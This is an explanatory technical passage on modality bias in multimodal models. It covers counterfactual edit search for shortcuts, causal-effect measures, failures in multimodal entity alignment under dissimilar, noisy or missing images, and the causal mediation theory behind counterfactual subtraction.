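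Two diffusion models, which are generative models trained to restore corrupted data, propose the edits. The image model adds noise to the picture, or to one window of it, and fills in plausible content. The text model masks lines or sentences and writes replacements. CMA scores several candidates with the classifier, copies those that make the original answer less likely, and drops the others. It accepts a candidate if the classifier's answer changes and stays changed after the image model has noised and restored the picture several more times. The search needs only the classifier's scores, so it can work on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

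CMA then scores all four combinations of original and edited image and text. The score is the log-odds of the original answer, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose it is 5 for the original pair, 3 for the original image with the edited text, −2 for the edited image with the original text, and −3 for the edited pair. Starting from the edited pair, restoring the image alone adds 6 and restoring the text alone adds 1. Restoring both adds 8, so the interaction is 8 − 6 − 1 = 1. The image's share of the total is 6/8, or 75%.

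To test CMA where the right answer was known, Hasić and colleagues paired pictures of handwritten digits with text records containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to report the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text. On 100 inputs for each classifier, CMA always identified the right modality and gave it an average share of about 88%. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates out interactions, identified the right modality every time too. MM-SHAP, another earlier measure, ranked the image first in only 28% of cases for the classifier that reported the picture's digit.

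A second experiment planted shortcuts in two datasets. In Synthetic MNIST, the digit data, the shortcuts were a small marker in the corner of the image and a line of text naming a site. In OpenI, a set of chest X-rays with written reports, the shortcut was a hospital's mark on the image. CMA compared each prediction's image, text and interaction contributions with those of a reference set and ranked the most unusual predictions first. The AUROC, the probability that a random shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a random clean one, was 0.987 on Synthetic MNIST and 1.000 on OpenI.

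InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, so the edits add almost nothing to detection. They are better at locating the shortcut within the image. The overlap between the edited region and the planted mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, against 0.56 and 0.15 for the best competing method. All these figures come from small samples of at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays.

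The planted shortcuts were also rare, affecting 2% of the digit inputs for each type and 6% of the X-rays. CMA searches for departures from a model's usual behaviour, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may look typical. This seriously limits its use for the shortcuts described earlier, such as answering "tennis" to any question about sport, because they are the model's usual behaviour. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, which restricts it to offline checks.

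### Causal effects as a measurement

A researcher can use an estimated causal effect to measure a model's reliance on one modality, without subtracting it from the model's scores. An early example for multimodal language models is MORE, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from *Quantifying and Mitigating Unimodal Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024). In one question, the model sees a Chrysler PT Cruiser and must choose which brand follows this vehicle in its product line. The correct option is Fiat. Of the wrong options, "Tesla" is the answer a text-only model gave, "Chrysler PT Cruiser" only names what the picture shows, and "The Chrysler Corporation" ignores part of the question.

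The causal measure is the share of answers that change after an intervention. Asking a different question about the same image, or substituting an image of a different object, changes the correct answer, so the model's answer should change too. Rephrasing the question, or using another photograph of the same object, does not change the correct answer, so any change in the model's answer counts as a direct effect of wording or background. The models of the time often changed their answers after both kinds of intervention, and rephrasing changed more answers than using another photograph of the same object. But a change after rephrasing may show only that the model is unstable, not that it neglects the image. Each estimate used 100 samples, so its margin of error can approach 10 percentage points.

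The best unaided model, Gemini Pro Vision, scored 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models favored the wrong options. The paper's other evidence is weaker. It reports that every model chose the text-only or picture-only option more than 40% of the time, but random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Lin and colleagues use causal effects to label items in misinformation benchmarks. For each post, a language model picks out the core words of the text, a vision-language model locates the main object in the image, and the rest is treated as irrelevant content. Image-only, text-only and combined detectors then score these pieces. The effect of each causal path is the change in output when its piece replaces a blank. For a direct path, the other paths are held at their blank values. An item is labeled "image-biased" if its strongest path runs directly from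 the image to the output, "text-biased" if that path runs directly from the text, and "balanced" if it runs through the combination.

Three annotators checked 300 items from each of two benchmarks, Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. The causal labels agreed with theirs on 64.7% and 68.3% of items. The annotators had called 75% and 74% balanced, so labelling every item "balanced" would have matched them more often. A vote combining the causal labels with two other measures raised agreement to 79.3% and 83.3%. One of these measures is based on each modality's contribution to a correct prediction, and the other on attention inside a vision-language model. Replacing only the combined detector lowered the causal method's agreement on MMFakeBench from 68.3% to 44.0%. Since the causal labels come from these detectors, they don't establish how another model reaches its answer on the same post.

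### What each test can miss

| Test | What it detects | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Single-modality baseline | One modality is enough to predict many answers | Whether the multimodal model uses that route |
| Blanking or shuffling an input | The trained model's output depends on that input | Whether the input acts alone or in combination; unnatural test pairs |
| Linear probe on each encoder | Label information in each representation | Whether the joint classifier uses it; undertrained or uninformative |
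| Edits that change the prediction | Which modality, and which part of it, can change an answer | Shortcuts common enough to look normal |
| Answer changes under controlled interventions | Sensitivity to wording or background that should not matter | General instability that resembles reliance |
| Strongest causal path for each item | Items that one modality may be enough to decide | Results change with the choice of detector |

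## Why the shortcut fails on dissimilar, noisy and scarce data

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as people, places and organisations. Two graphs often hold the same entity under different names, such as "Steve_Jobs" in one and "Steven_Paul_Jobs" in the other. *Multi-modal entity alignment* is the task of matching these entries using their images and facts. The task is useful for studying how reliance on one modality fails, because an entity's images in the two graphs may look different, contain noise or be missing, and labelled pairs are often scarce.

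The model trains on *seeds*, pairs of entities already known to match. For each remaining entity in the first graph, it ranks the candidates in the second. The usual score, Hits@1, is the share of entities whose true match ranks first. A common benchmark, FB15K-DB15K, has 12,846 known pairs, and researchers use 20%, 50% or 80% of them as seeds.

### Why image matching is the easy route

Alignment models usually get their image representations from VGG-16 or a similar pretrained network, so two portraits of the same person tend to have similar representations before the model has trained on any seeds. Some methods use image similarity to start an alignment without seeds.

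Facts are harder to compare because each graph has its own set of relation types. FB15K has 1,345, DB15K has 279, and YAGO15K, which replaces DB15K in a second benchmark, has 32. The model has to learn from the seeds which relation types in one graph correspond to which in the other.

Su, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Bias in Multi-modal Entity Alignment from a Causal Perspective*, believe that models therefore lean on the images until the task degrades into image matching. They offer this as an explanation of the failures described below, not as a measured result. Some evidence points the other way. Zhang, Zhang and Chiang (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, removed one input at a time from their own alignment model, with 80% of the FB15K-DB15K pairs as seeds. Hits@1 fell by 1.9 points without images, 4.2 without attributes such as dates and coordinates, and 5.2 without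 relations. The drop without images measures how much they add to the other inputs, which may differ from how heavily the full model weights them. Still, it is harder to show that images dominate than that they are quick to use.

### True matches with dissimilar images

The two graphs often have dissimilar images for the same entity. Su and colleagues measured the similarity of paired images by the cosine between their VGG-16 representations, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the FB15K-DB15K test data, 86.3% of true pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and 43.7% had a similarity below 0.3. Existing methods performed poorly on these low-similarity pairs.

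A low similarity doesn't cause an error by itself. The error comes when a wrong candidate has a more similar image and the model gives images too much weight. Suppose a model scores each candidate by a weighted sum of image similarity and graph similarity:

| Candidate | Image similarity | Graph similarity | Score with weights 0.6 (image) and 0.4 (graph) | Score with weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
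| True match | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| False match | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In this example, the model picks the false match when the image has more weight, and the true match whenever the image weight is below one half.

Su and colleagues give four cases from a benchmark that matches Chinese and English entries, in which the same entity has different images in the two graphs. China Railway has an office building in one graph and a logo in the other. Fudan University has an emblem and a view of its campus, the University of Alabama has an emblem and a modern logo, and the Vietnamese province of Quang Ngai has a landscape and a map. Without its correction for image bias, their model ranked the true match eighth for Quang Ngai and second for the other three. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

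A smaller fixed weight on images would not solve the problem, because the facts can also differ. Suppose the true match scores 0.9 on image and 0.3 on graph, while a false one scores 0.3 and 0.8. The image-heavy weights now rank the true match first, by 0.66 to 0.50, but the exchanged weights rank the false one first, by 0.60 to 0.54.

Such differences in the facts are common. Zhang and colleagues compared how much information the two graphs hold about the same entity. They computed |a − b|/(a + b) for the two graphs' counts of neighbours, relation types and attributes, then averaged the three results. A value of 0.33 means that one count is about twice the other. The average exceeded 0.33 for 75.4% of true pairs in FB15K-DB15K and 92.1% in FB15K-YAGO15K. The entity "Mayor", for example, has 190 neighbours in one graph and 39 in the other. In a failed match for this entity, they found that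 MEAformer, a widely used alignment model that sets its weights separately for each entity, had put 71.2% of the weight on the graph neighbours, so the error seems to have come from too much reliance on the graph, not on the image.

The low-similarity pairs come from the ordinary test set, whereas the VQA-CP splits change how often each answer occurs. If the seeds resemble the test pairs, about 1,100 of the 2,569 seeds in the 20% setting also have an image similarity below 0.3. Image matching would then fail on many training pairs too, unless the true match still had the most similar image among the candidates. The failures are therefore good evidence that one weighting doesn't suit every pair, but weaker evidence of a modality shortcut, because a shortcut has to work on the training data.

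### Corrupted inputs

Noise can do more damage than a missing input. If the image in the first example is missing and the model sets its similarity to zero for every candidate, only the graph part of the score remains, and the true match wins by 0.36 to 0.12. A corrupted image still produces a similarity for each candidate, and the model gives it the same weight as a clean one. If the corruption makes a wrong candidate look similar, the dominant modality can outweigh correct evidence from the other. The detector that missed the firefighter made a related error.

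To test noise in entity alignment, Su and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the images at increasing rates, with 20% of the pairs as seeds. Every existing method they tested lost accuracy as the noise increased. They assume that more noise brings more bias, but even an unbiased model that uses images would lose accuracy as the images got worse. Testing whether the corrupted images mislead a model requires comparing its accuracy with those images to its accuracy with no images.

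Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, made that comparison on 14 large models that accept text, pictures and sound. Six were proprietary and eight were open models or had open interfaces. The test had 273 multiple-choice questions from three existing benchmarks, and annotators had checked that each could be answered from the three inputs together. The researchers damaged one input at a time, in 14 ways and at four levels of severity. For example, they dropped or shuffled words, added noise to the picture, or muted part of the sound. When a type of damage was random, they averaged the results over up to three versions of it. Annotators also discarded the damaged pictures and sounds that people could no longer interpret, about a fifth of the total.

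For each modality, Kang and colleagues subtracted the accuracy with the corrupted input from the accuracy with that input removed. A positive difference means that the model was more accurate without the input than with the corrupted version. The average difference was +1.93 percentage points for vision and +2.69 for sound, and both differences were positive for all 14 models. For text, the average was −4.27, so even corrupted text was better than none on average.

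The paper's other results support the figure for sound but not the one for vision. The table's averages are calculated from the paper's results for each of the 14 models. At the highest severity, the most damaging corruption was dropped words for text, added noise for vision and muting for sound.

| Modality | Accuracy with the modality removed (%) | Accuracy under its most damaging corruption (%) | Reported harm compared with removal (points) |
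|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.5 | 62.6 | −4.27 |
| Vision | 61.2 | 62.4 | +1.93 |
| Sound | 68.1 | 66.4 | +2.69 |

Average accuracy on undamaged inputs was 73.8%. The models were less accurate with 70% of the sound muted than with no sound at all, which is consistent with the reported effect. The real harm may be larger, because annotators discarded more than half of these muted clips and the rest were probably easier. But average accuracy was slightly higher with even the heaviest visual noise than with no picture. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 70.4% with heavy noise and 58.1% with no picture, yet the paper reports that corrupted vision hurt this model by 2.68 points more than absent vision. The visual effect therefore needs confirmation.

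Text was the dominant input in most of the models, since removing it reduced accuracy more than removing either other input in 11 of the 14. It was also the only input that still helped when corrupted, and the harmful corruptions were in the other two. These results therefore do not show that a corrupted *dominant* input is worse than a missing one.

Another result fits the idea that an input can mislead because it still looks usable. Kang and colleagues combined heavy visual noise with either mild or heavy damage to the text. All 14 models did worse with the mildly damaged text than with the heavily damaged text, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The models may have relied more on the picture when the text was plainly broken, but Kang and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't identify the mechanism.

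Harder questions do not fully explain the models' losses. On questions whose original answer remained defensible, the worst visual corruption lowered the models' accuracy by 11.0 points and people's by 2.2. For sound, the losses were 7.0 and 1.5 points.

Corruption also made the models' stated confidence less useful. Four of them labelled 12% to 23% of their wrong answers high-confidence on clean inputs, and 28% to 35% under the most damaging combination of corruptions. A system that lowered an input's weight only when the model reported uncertainty would miss many of these errors.

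### Few training pairs

A pretrained image representation already makes similar pictures easy to match, while the graph encoder has to learn correspondences from the seed pairs. This puts the graph encoder at a disadvantage when seeds are scarce, since a rare type of relation may hardly occur among 2,569 pairs. If the graph representation stays poor, giving more weight to images is sensible on average, but the model then also applies that weight to pairs whose images differ.

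The amount of training also matters. Su and colleagues went through the seeds 200 times in batches of 1,000 pairs. Before the model adds any pairs of its own, this gives about 600 updates with 20% of the pairs as seeds and 2,200 with 80%. A feature that takes many updates to learn has less chance to catch up when there are fewer seeds. As in the earlier analyses of joint training, the error signal from a seed also fades once the model ranks it correctly, even if the model relied mainly on the image.

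Experiments support only part of this account. Su and colleagues' comparison includes methods that use no images:

| Hits@1 on FB15K-DB15K (%) | Inputs | 20% seeds | 50% seeds | 80% seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Graph only | 7.8 | 23.0 | 42.6 |
| GCN-align | Graph only | 5.3 | 22.6 | 41.4 |
| MCLEA | Graph and images | 44.7 | 62.6 | 75.2 |
| MEAformer | Graph and images | 55.8 | 69.8 | 79.4 |

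The graph-only methods, TransE and GCN-align, lose about 35 points between the largest and smallest seed sets, while MEAformer loses about 24. They are also older and simpler than MEAformer, so the difference isn't due to images alone. The table is still consistent with the premise that graph matching needs many seeds. It doesn't show that models rely more on images when seeds are scarce, because accuracy also falls steeply in the methods that use no images.

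That second step is still a conjecture. Su and colleagues believe that limited training data makes the bias worse, and their correction brings larger gains with 20% seeds than with 80%. But accuracy is lower with 20% seeds, which leaves more room for any improvement. A more direct test would be to train the same model on different numbers of seeds, shuffle the images at test time, and check whether accuracy falls proportionally more with fewer seeds.

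### Missing images and random fillers

In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues describe, about 10% of the entities in FB15K and 27% in YAGO15K have no image, while almost all in DB15K have one. Alignment models still need an image vector for each entity, so programmers often fill the gaps with random numbers or the average of the available images. Zhang and colleagues argue that these fillers can distort the match, because the model may give them as much weight as real evidence.

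In the usual design, the model combines an entity's inputs as

h = Σ π_m · h_m / ‖h_m‖

where h_m is the representation of modality m and π_m is its weight. Dividing by the length ‖h_m‖ puts every input on the same scale, so a random filler counts as much as a real image with the same weight.

The effect depends on which entity lacks the image. Suppose the true match has a random filler vector in place of its image, and the false match has a real image. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular to most other vectors, so the true match's image similarity is about 0. With the image-heavy weights from the first example, the true match scores 0.36 and the false match still scores 0.60. If the model ignored the filler and scored the true match on the graph alone, it would score 0.90.

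If the entity being looked up has the filler instead, its image similarity to every candidate is close to zero, so the ranking depends mostly on the graph. Chance can still matter when there are many candidates. If the vectors have 300 entries and their directions are spread evenly, the similarities vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Among 12,000 candidates, the highest similarity would be about 0.2 by chance. With an image weight of 0.6, that adds about 0.13 to the candidate's score, enough to change a close ranking.

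Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the actor Zachary Quinto, whose image was missing. MEAformer gave too much weight to the filler used in its place and ranked a wrong entity first. The researchers selected this case and didn't separate the filler's effect from other causes. In another of their failed matches, no input was missing but the two graphs described the entity very differently, and the true match ranked much lower, at 137th.

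Their remedy, ALMEA, replaces fillers with estimates. During training, it randomly hides some inputs and reconstructs them from the rest using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data. A second component brings the internal representations of matching entities closer together, so differences between the graphs affect the weights less. A third adds new training pairs from the model's own predictions. It starts with pairs in which each entity is the other's nearest neighbour, then favours those that represent many others and differ from the existing seeds.

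Zhang and colleagues compared ALMEA with SimDiff, the strongest earlier method in most of their tests:

| Hits@1 (%) | SimDiff | ALMEA without added pairs | ALMEA with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-DB15K, 20% seeds | 44.4 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| FB15K-DB15K, 80% seeds | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| FB15K-YAGO15K, 20% seeds | 36.6 | 36.9 | 42.1 |
| FB15K-YAGO15K, 80% seeds | 71.3 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

Adding pairs, which has little to do with missing images, brings most of the improvement when seeds are few but lowers accuracy when they are many. At 20% seeds, the first two components alone add 2.4 points on FB15K-DB15K but only 0.3 on FB15K-YAGO15K, where far more images are missing. At 80% seeds, they add more on FB15K-YAGO15K (3.2 points) than on FB15K-DB15K (1.7). When Zhang and colleagues stopped hiding inputs during training, Hits@1 at 80% seeds fell by 3.3 points on FB15K-DB15K and 2.0 on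 FB15K-YAGO15K. Hiding inputs therefore helps, but perhaps more by reducing over-reliance in general than by compensating for missing images.

The large lead at 20% seeds also depends on how the earlier methods were trained. Su and colleagues, who let models add pairs during training, report 61.5% for SimDiff and 55.8% for MEAformer on FB15K-DB15K with 20% seeds. Zhang and colleagues report 44.4% and 41.7%, which suggests that they trained both models on the original seeds alone. With added pairs, ALMEA reaches 50.8%, which is below both of Su and colleagues' figures.

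## Total, direct and indirect effects

In entity alignment, no fixed weight on the images suits every pair. Counterfactual subtraction estimates, for each example, how much of the score the dominant modality produced by itself, and subtracts that amount. It comes from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. Researchers developed this analysis for studies of people, where some of the quantities it defines can't be observed. A programmer can compute the same quantities exactly in a neural network, but the results describe only the network.

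### A cause, a mediator and an outcome

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The simplest graph for mediation has three variables and two routes:

```
X → Y
X → M → Y
```

X is the cause, Y is the outcome, and M is the *mediator*, which carries part of X's influence to Y. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill indirectly lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy. Pearl considers the direct effect more useful for scientific explanation because, unlike the total effect, it does not depend on how likely the women taking the pill were to become pregnant.

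Let Y(x, m) be the outcome if someone sets X to x and M to m, and let M(x) be the value M naturally takes when X is x. An effect is a difference between outcomes, so defining one requires a *reference value* of X, which in a drug trial is usually no treatment. If 0 is the reference value and 1 is the actual value, Y(1, M(1)) is the ordinary outcome with treatment and Y(0, M(0)) is the ordinary outcome without it. Mediation analysis adds mixed cases such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with treatment when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without treatment.

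For example, suppose that

Y = 2x + m + 3xm

and that the mediator simply copies the cause, so m = x. The four possible outcomes are Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 2, Y(0, 1) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 6. They give five effects:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
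| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 6 − 1 = 5 |

"Natural" means that the mediator takes a value it would have had by itself. A *controlled* direct effect fixes the mediator at a value the researcher chooses. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding another variable constant can't block the arrow from X to Y.

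Authors name these effects differently. Pearl's natural direct effect is the "pure" direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) uses "natural indirect effect" for Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which the literature on multimodal models calls the TIE.

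### Where the interaction goes

In the example, the NDE of 2 comes from the term 2x, and the NIE of 1 comes from the term m. Together they account for half of the total effect. The other 3 comes from the *interaction* term 3xm, which adds to the outcome only when the cause and the mediator are both present. Both the TIE (1 + 3 = 4) and the TDE (2 + 3 = 5) include the interaction, so the total effect equals either NDE + TIE or TDE + NIE.

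For any outcome function, the TIE exceeds the NIE by

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)),

which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* defines as the mediated interaction. When it is zero, the TIE and NIE are equal. Pearl's paper has no separate names for the TIE and TDE, but its formulas contain them as effects of the reverse change. If X goes from 1 back to 0 and only the mediator responds, the outcome in the example falls from 6 to 2. The NIE of the reversal is −4, and the TIE is the same number with the opposite sign.

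A total effect can come entirely from an interaction between the treatment and the mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the NDE and the NIE are both zero even though the drug works, and the TIE equals the total effect.

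### Two modalities and a fused mediator

For a model that receives a text t and an image v, let K be the fused representation and Y the score of one candidate answer. In the graph that Niu and colleagues use for visual question answering, three arrows lead to the score:

```
t → Y
v → Y
(t, v) → K → Y
```

Let Y(t, v, k) be the score for given values of all three, and let t\* and v\* be the *reference inputs*, which stand for "no text" and "no image". The fused representation is k when both inputs are present and k\* when it is blocked. Then

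TE = Y(t, v, k) − Y(t\*, v\*, k\*)

NDE of the text = Y(t, v\*, k\*) − Y(t\*, v\*, k\*)

TIE = TE − NDE = Y(t, v, k) − Y(t, v\*, k\*)

The score without any input appears in both TE and NDE, so subtracting NDE from TE leaves the full score minus the score with only the text present. If the image is the dominant modality, t and v change places. The name "total indirect effect" is slightly imprecise here. The total effect comes from changing both inputs and the direct effect from changing only the text, so the difference includes the image's own direct effect as well as everything that passes through K.

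Two ways of computing the subtracted score can give different results. One follows the definition and blocks K completely. The other only replaces the image with a blank one, which leaves the text connected to K. Suppose the fused branch has learned to ignore the image and adds 3 to "yellow" for any question about bananas, while the text branch adds nothing. Blocking K gives a direct effect of 0, so the subtraction leaves the whole bias in place. Blanking only the image gives a text-only score of 3, and subtracting that removes the bias.

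The estimated direct effect therefore depends on what each branch contributes to the predictions, even when the predictions are the same. Niu and colleagues train the text branch to answer questions by itself, which makes it more likely to learn the bias but doesn't prevent the fused branch from learning the bias too.

The choice between TIE and NIE affects how answers are ranked when the branches interact. During training, Cadene and colleagues' RUBi model scores each answer as z_k·σ(z_q), where z_k is the fused branch's score for that answer and σ(z_q) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the question alone. At test time, RUBi drops the question branch and ranks answers by z_k. In *Supplementary Materials for "Counterfactual VQA"*, Niu and colleagues show that this is the same as ranking by the NIE. Ranking by the TIE uses (z_k − c)·σ(z_q), where c is the constant that replaces z_k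 when K is blocked.

Some invented scores, with c = 0.5, illustrate the difference:

| Question | Answer | z_k | σ(z_q) | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this room large or small? (small in the picture) | small | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| | yes | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| What colour are the bananas? (green in the picture) | green | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| | yellow | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

For the room, the NIE ranks "yes" first. The TIE ranks "small" first because the wording of the question makes "yes" an unlikely answer. Niu and colleagues choose the TIE to keep this kind of context. But for the bananas, the NIE gives the right answer and the TIE gives the wrong one, because the interaction preserves whatever the question branch has learned, including its bias towards yellow.

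### Exact effects inside a network

In a study of people, Y(1, M(0)) cannot be observed because it combines treatment with the value the mediator would take without treatment. Robins and Richardson (2010) explain in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that, to observe it, a researcher would have to withhold the treatment, record the mediator, and return each person to their earlier state. The researcher would then give the treatment while forcing the mediator to its recorded value.

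This is easy with a trained network because the weights stay fixed. A programmer can run the network on the reference inputs, store the fused representation, then run the network again with the real text and replace the new representation with the stored one. The result is exact and needs no assumptions about hidden causes. The effects are causal in the sense that they are differences made by actual interventions on the program.

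However, these are effects on a model's score. A large direct effect of the question on "yellow" means that the words alone raise the score for that answer. Neither the effect nor the graph shows whether the link between words and answer will hold in new data. In the pill example, the direct effect is stable, whereas subtraction methods assume that the direct effect of the dominant modality is unreliable. That assumption is about the data and needs its own evidence, such as a test with changed answer frequencies.

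The effects also depend on the reference input, even when the function and the actual input stay the same. In the polynomial example, suppose the reference value of x is −1 instead of 0. The outcome at the new reference is −2 − 1 + 3 = 0, so the total effect is still 6. With x = 1 and the mediator at −1, the outcome is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. The direct effect is now −2 instead of 2, and the TIE is 8 instead of 4.

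No network input inherently means "nothing", so the reference is a modelling choice. Niu and colleagues give every answer the same constant score when an input is absent, and Su and colleagues use zeros in entity alignment. A black rectangle is still a picture, and a model asked about its colour may answer "black". An average of many image representations still contains information about typical pictures. A method's results therefore apply to the reference it uses, and a fair test would try several references.

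### Estimating the effects from data about people

The assumptions return when researchers want to estimate natural effects from data about people. Andrews and Didelez use the example of knee replacement, which may improve quality of life partly by helping patients walk faster. Surgery is the cause, and walking speed is the mediator. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four assumptions that together are sufficient. Applied to this example, they are:

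- *Consistency*: patients who had surgery show the walking speed and quality of life that the notation assigns to surgery, and likewise for patients who did not.
- *Positivity*: every kind of patient has some chance of having surgery and of not having it, and some chance of each walking speed in either case.
- *Single-world ignorability*: among patients with the same measured background, no hidden factor influences both who has surgery and how they fare, or both walking speed and quality of life.
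- *Cross-world ignorability*: among such patients, the quality of life they would have with surgery at a given walking speed is independent of how fast they would walk without surgery.

If all four hold, the average of Y(1, M(0)) among patients with the same background is

Σ_m E[Y | X = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | X = 0).

The formula weights the average outcome of treated patients at each mediator value by how common that value is among untreated patients.

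The cross-world assumption is the controversial one, because no patient is ever observed under both of the conditions it compares. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects. According to *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), no experiment can enforce the cross-world assumption and no data can refute it.

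Andrews and Didelez show how it could fail. They imagine a gene that slows walking by damaging the natural knee joint and also causes scarring after surgery. Replacing the joint ends the gene's effect on walking, but the scars lower quality of life. The gene therefore links walking speed *without* surgery to quality of life *with* surgery, although it doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group of patients.

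An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose half the patients carry the gene. Without surgery, carriers walk slowly and non-carriers walk normally. After surgery, half of each group walk normally. Surgery leaves scars on every carrier, and surgery patients have a good quality of life only if they walk normally and have no scars. Among surgery patients, half of those who walk normally have a good quality of life, and none of the slow walkers do. Half of all patients walk normally without surgery, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

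The true value comes from giving each surgery patient the walking speed they would have had without surgery. All the non-carriers then walk normally and have no scars, so the answer is 0.5, twice the estimate. Even an experiment that randomised both surgery and walking speed would not reveal the error unless it also measured the gene. Andrews and Didelez give bounds that don't use the cross-world assumption, which for these numbers run from 0 to 0.5.

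Researchers disagree about whether to make the cross-world assumption. In Pearl's models, the unexplained variation in each variable is independent of that in the others, and the assumption follows for a simple graph like this one. It doesn't follow in Robins's models, which include no assumptions that link incompatible settings. Even with Pearl's models, researchers generally can't identify the effects if the treatment changes a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, whether or not they measure that variable.

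Another objection is that natural effects don't correspond to anything a policy could do. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, discuss women on hormone replacement therapy, who have more mammograms and so more detected breast cancers. No policy could give an untreated woman exactly the screening she would have had on the therapy. They recommend controlled direct effects, which correspond to something a health service could do, such as screening everyone.

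Pearl replies that natural effects can answer practical questions, such as whether a drug would still work if its maker removed a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin. Robins and Richardson discuss a similar case, in which nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure and the rest of the cigarette doesn't affect blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the outcome of smoking with blood pressure at its non-smoking level. Splitting the treatment into components makes the claim testable, and effects defined this way are called *separable effects*.

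A multimodal network with separate branches allows the same split, because a programmer can send the real text to the text branch and the reference text to the fused branch. The objections to natural effects therefore don't apply to the model's own scores, though they still apply to any claim that the subtracted amount measures a bias in the process that produced the data.

### Subtraction as a correction for answer frequencies

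The causal definitions do not determine when subtraction will make answers more accurate. Bayes' rule does, provided the scores are log-probabilities. Let p be the distribution of the training data, and suppose the full model gives log p(y|v, t) for answer y and the text-only model gives log p(y|t). Their difference is

log p(y|v, t) − log p(y|t) = log [ p(y, v|t) / ( p(y|t) · p(v|t) ) ],

the *pointwise mutual information* of the answer and the image given the text. It is positive when the picture makes the answer more likely than the question alone did. Bayes' rule also gives

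log p(y|v, t) − log p(y|t) = log p(v|y, t) − log p(v|t).

The last term is the same for every answer, so the subtraction ranks answers by p(v|y, t), the probability of this picture if y were the right answer.

Now let q be the distribution of the test data. Suppose that the answers have different frequencies there but that p(v|y, t) is stable, so green bananas look the same as before and are only more or less common. Then

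log q(y|v, t) = log p(y|v, t) − log p(y|t) + log q(y|t) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer. The most accurate rule chooses the answer with the highest q(y|v, t). If all answers are equally common at test time for a given text, log q(y|t) is also constant and full subtraction is optimal. If the training frequencies still hold, q(y|t) equals p(y|t), the two terms cancel, and it is best to subtract nothing.

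Between these cases, a partial subtraction can be best. The model ranks answers by log p(y|v, t) − β·log p(y|t), where β is the *subtraction strength*. This ranking is optimal when q(y|t) is proportional to p(y|t)^(1−β), so β = 2 suits test data in which the frequencies are inverted.

As an example, suppose that 90% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and 10% are green, and that a picture shows the true colour clearly enough to identify it 80% of the time. The accuracy of each rule is:

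| Yellow bananas in the test data | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

With β = 0 the model always answers "yellow", because even when the picture looks green, yellow is still ahead by 9 to 4. With β = 1 it follows the picture, and with β = 2 it always answers "green". The bottom right figure shows why scores on benchmarks such as VQA-CP can mislead. In these benchmarks, the common training answers to a type of question become rare in the test, so a method can score well by subtracting too much, without using the image at all.

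The derivation also depends on accurate probabilities. If the text-only model puts yellow ahead of green by 81 to 1 when the true ratio is 9 to 1, subtracting at β = 1 has the effect that β = 2 would have with the true ratio. Using a blank picture to estimate p(y|t) may also introduce error, because p(y|t) is the average of p(y|v, t) over the pictures that accompany that question, and a network's response to one artificial picture may be quite different from that average.

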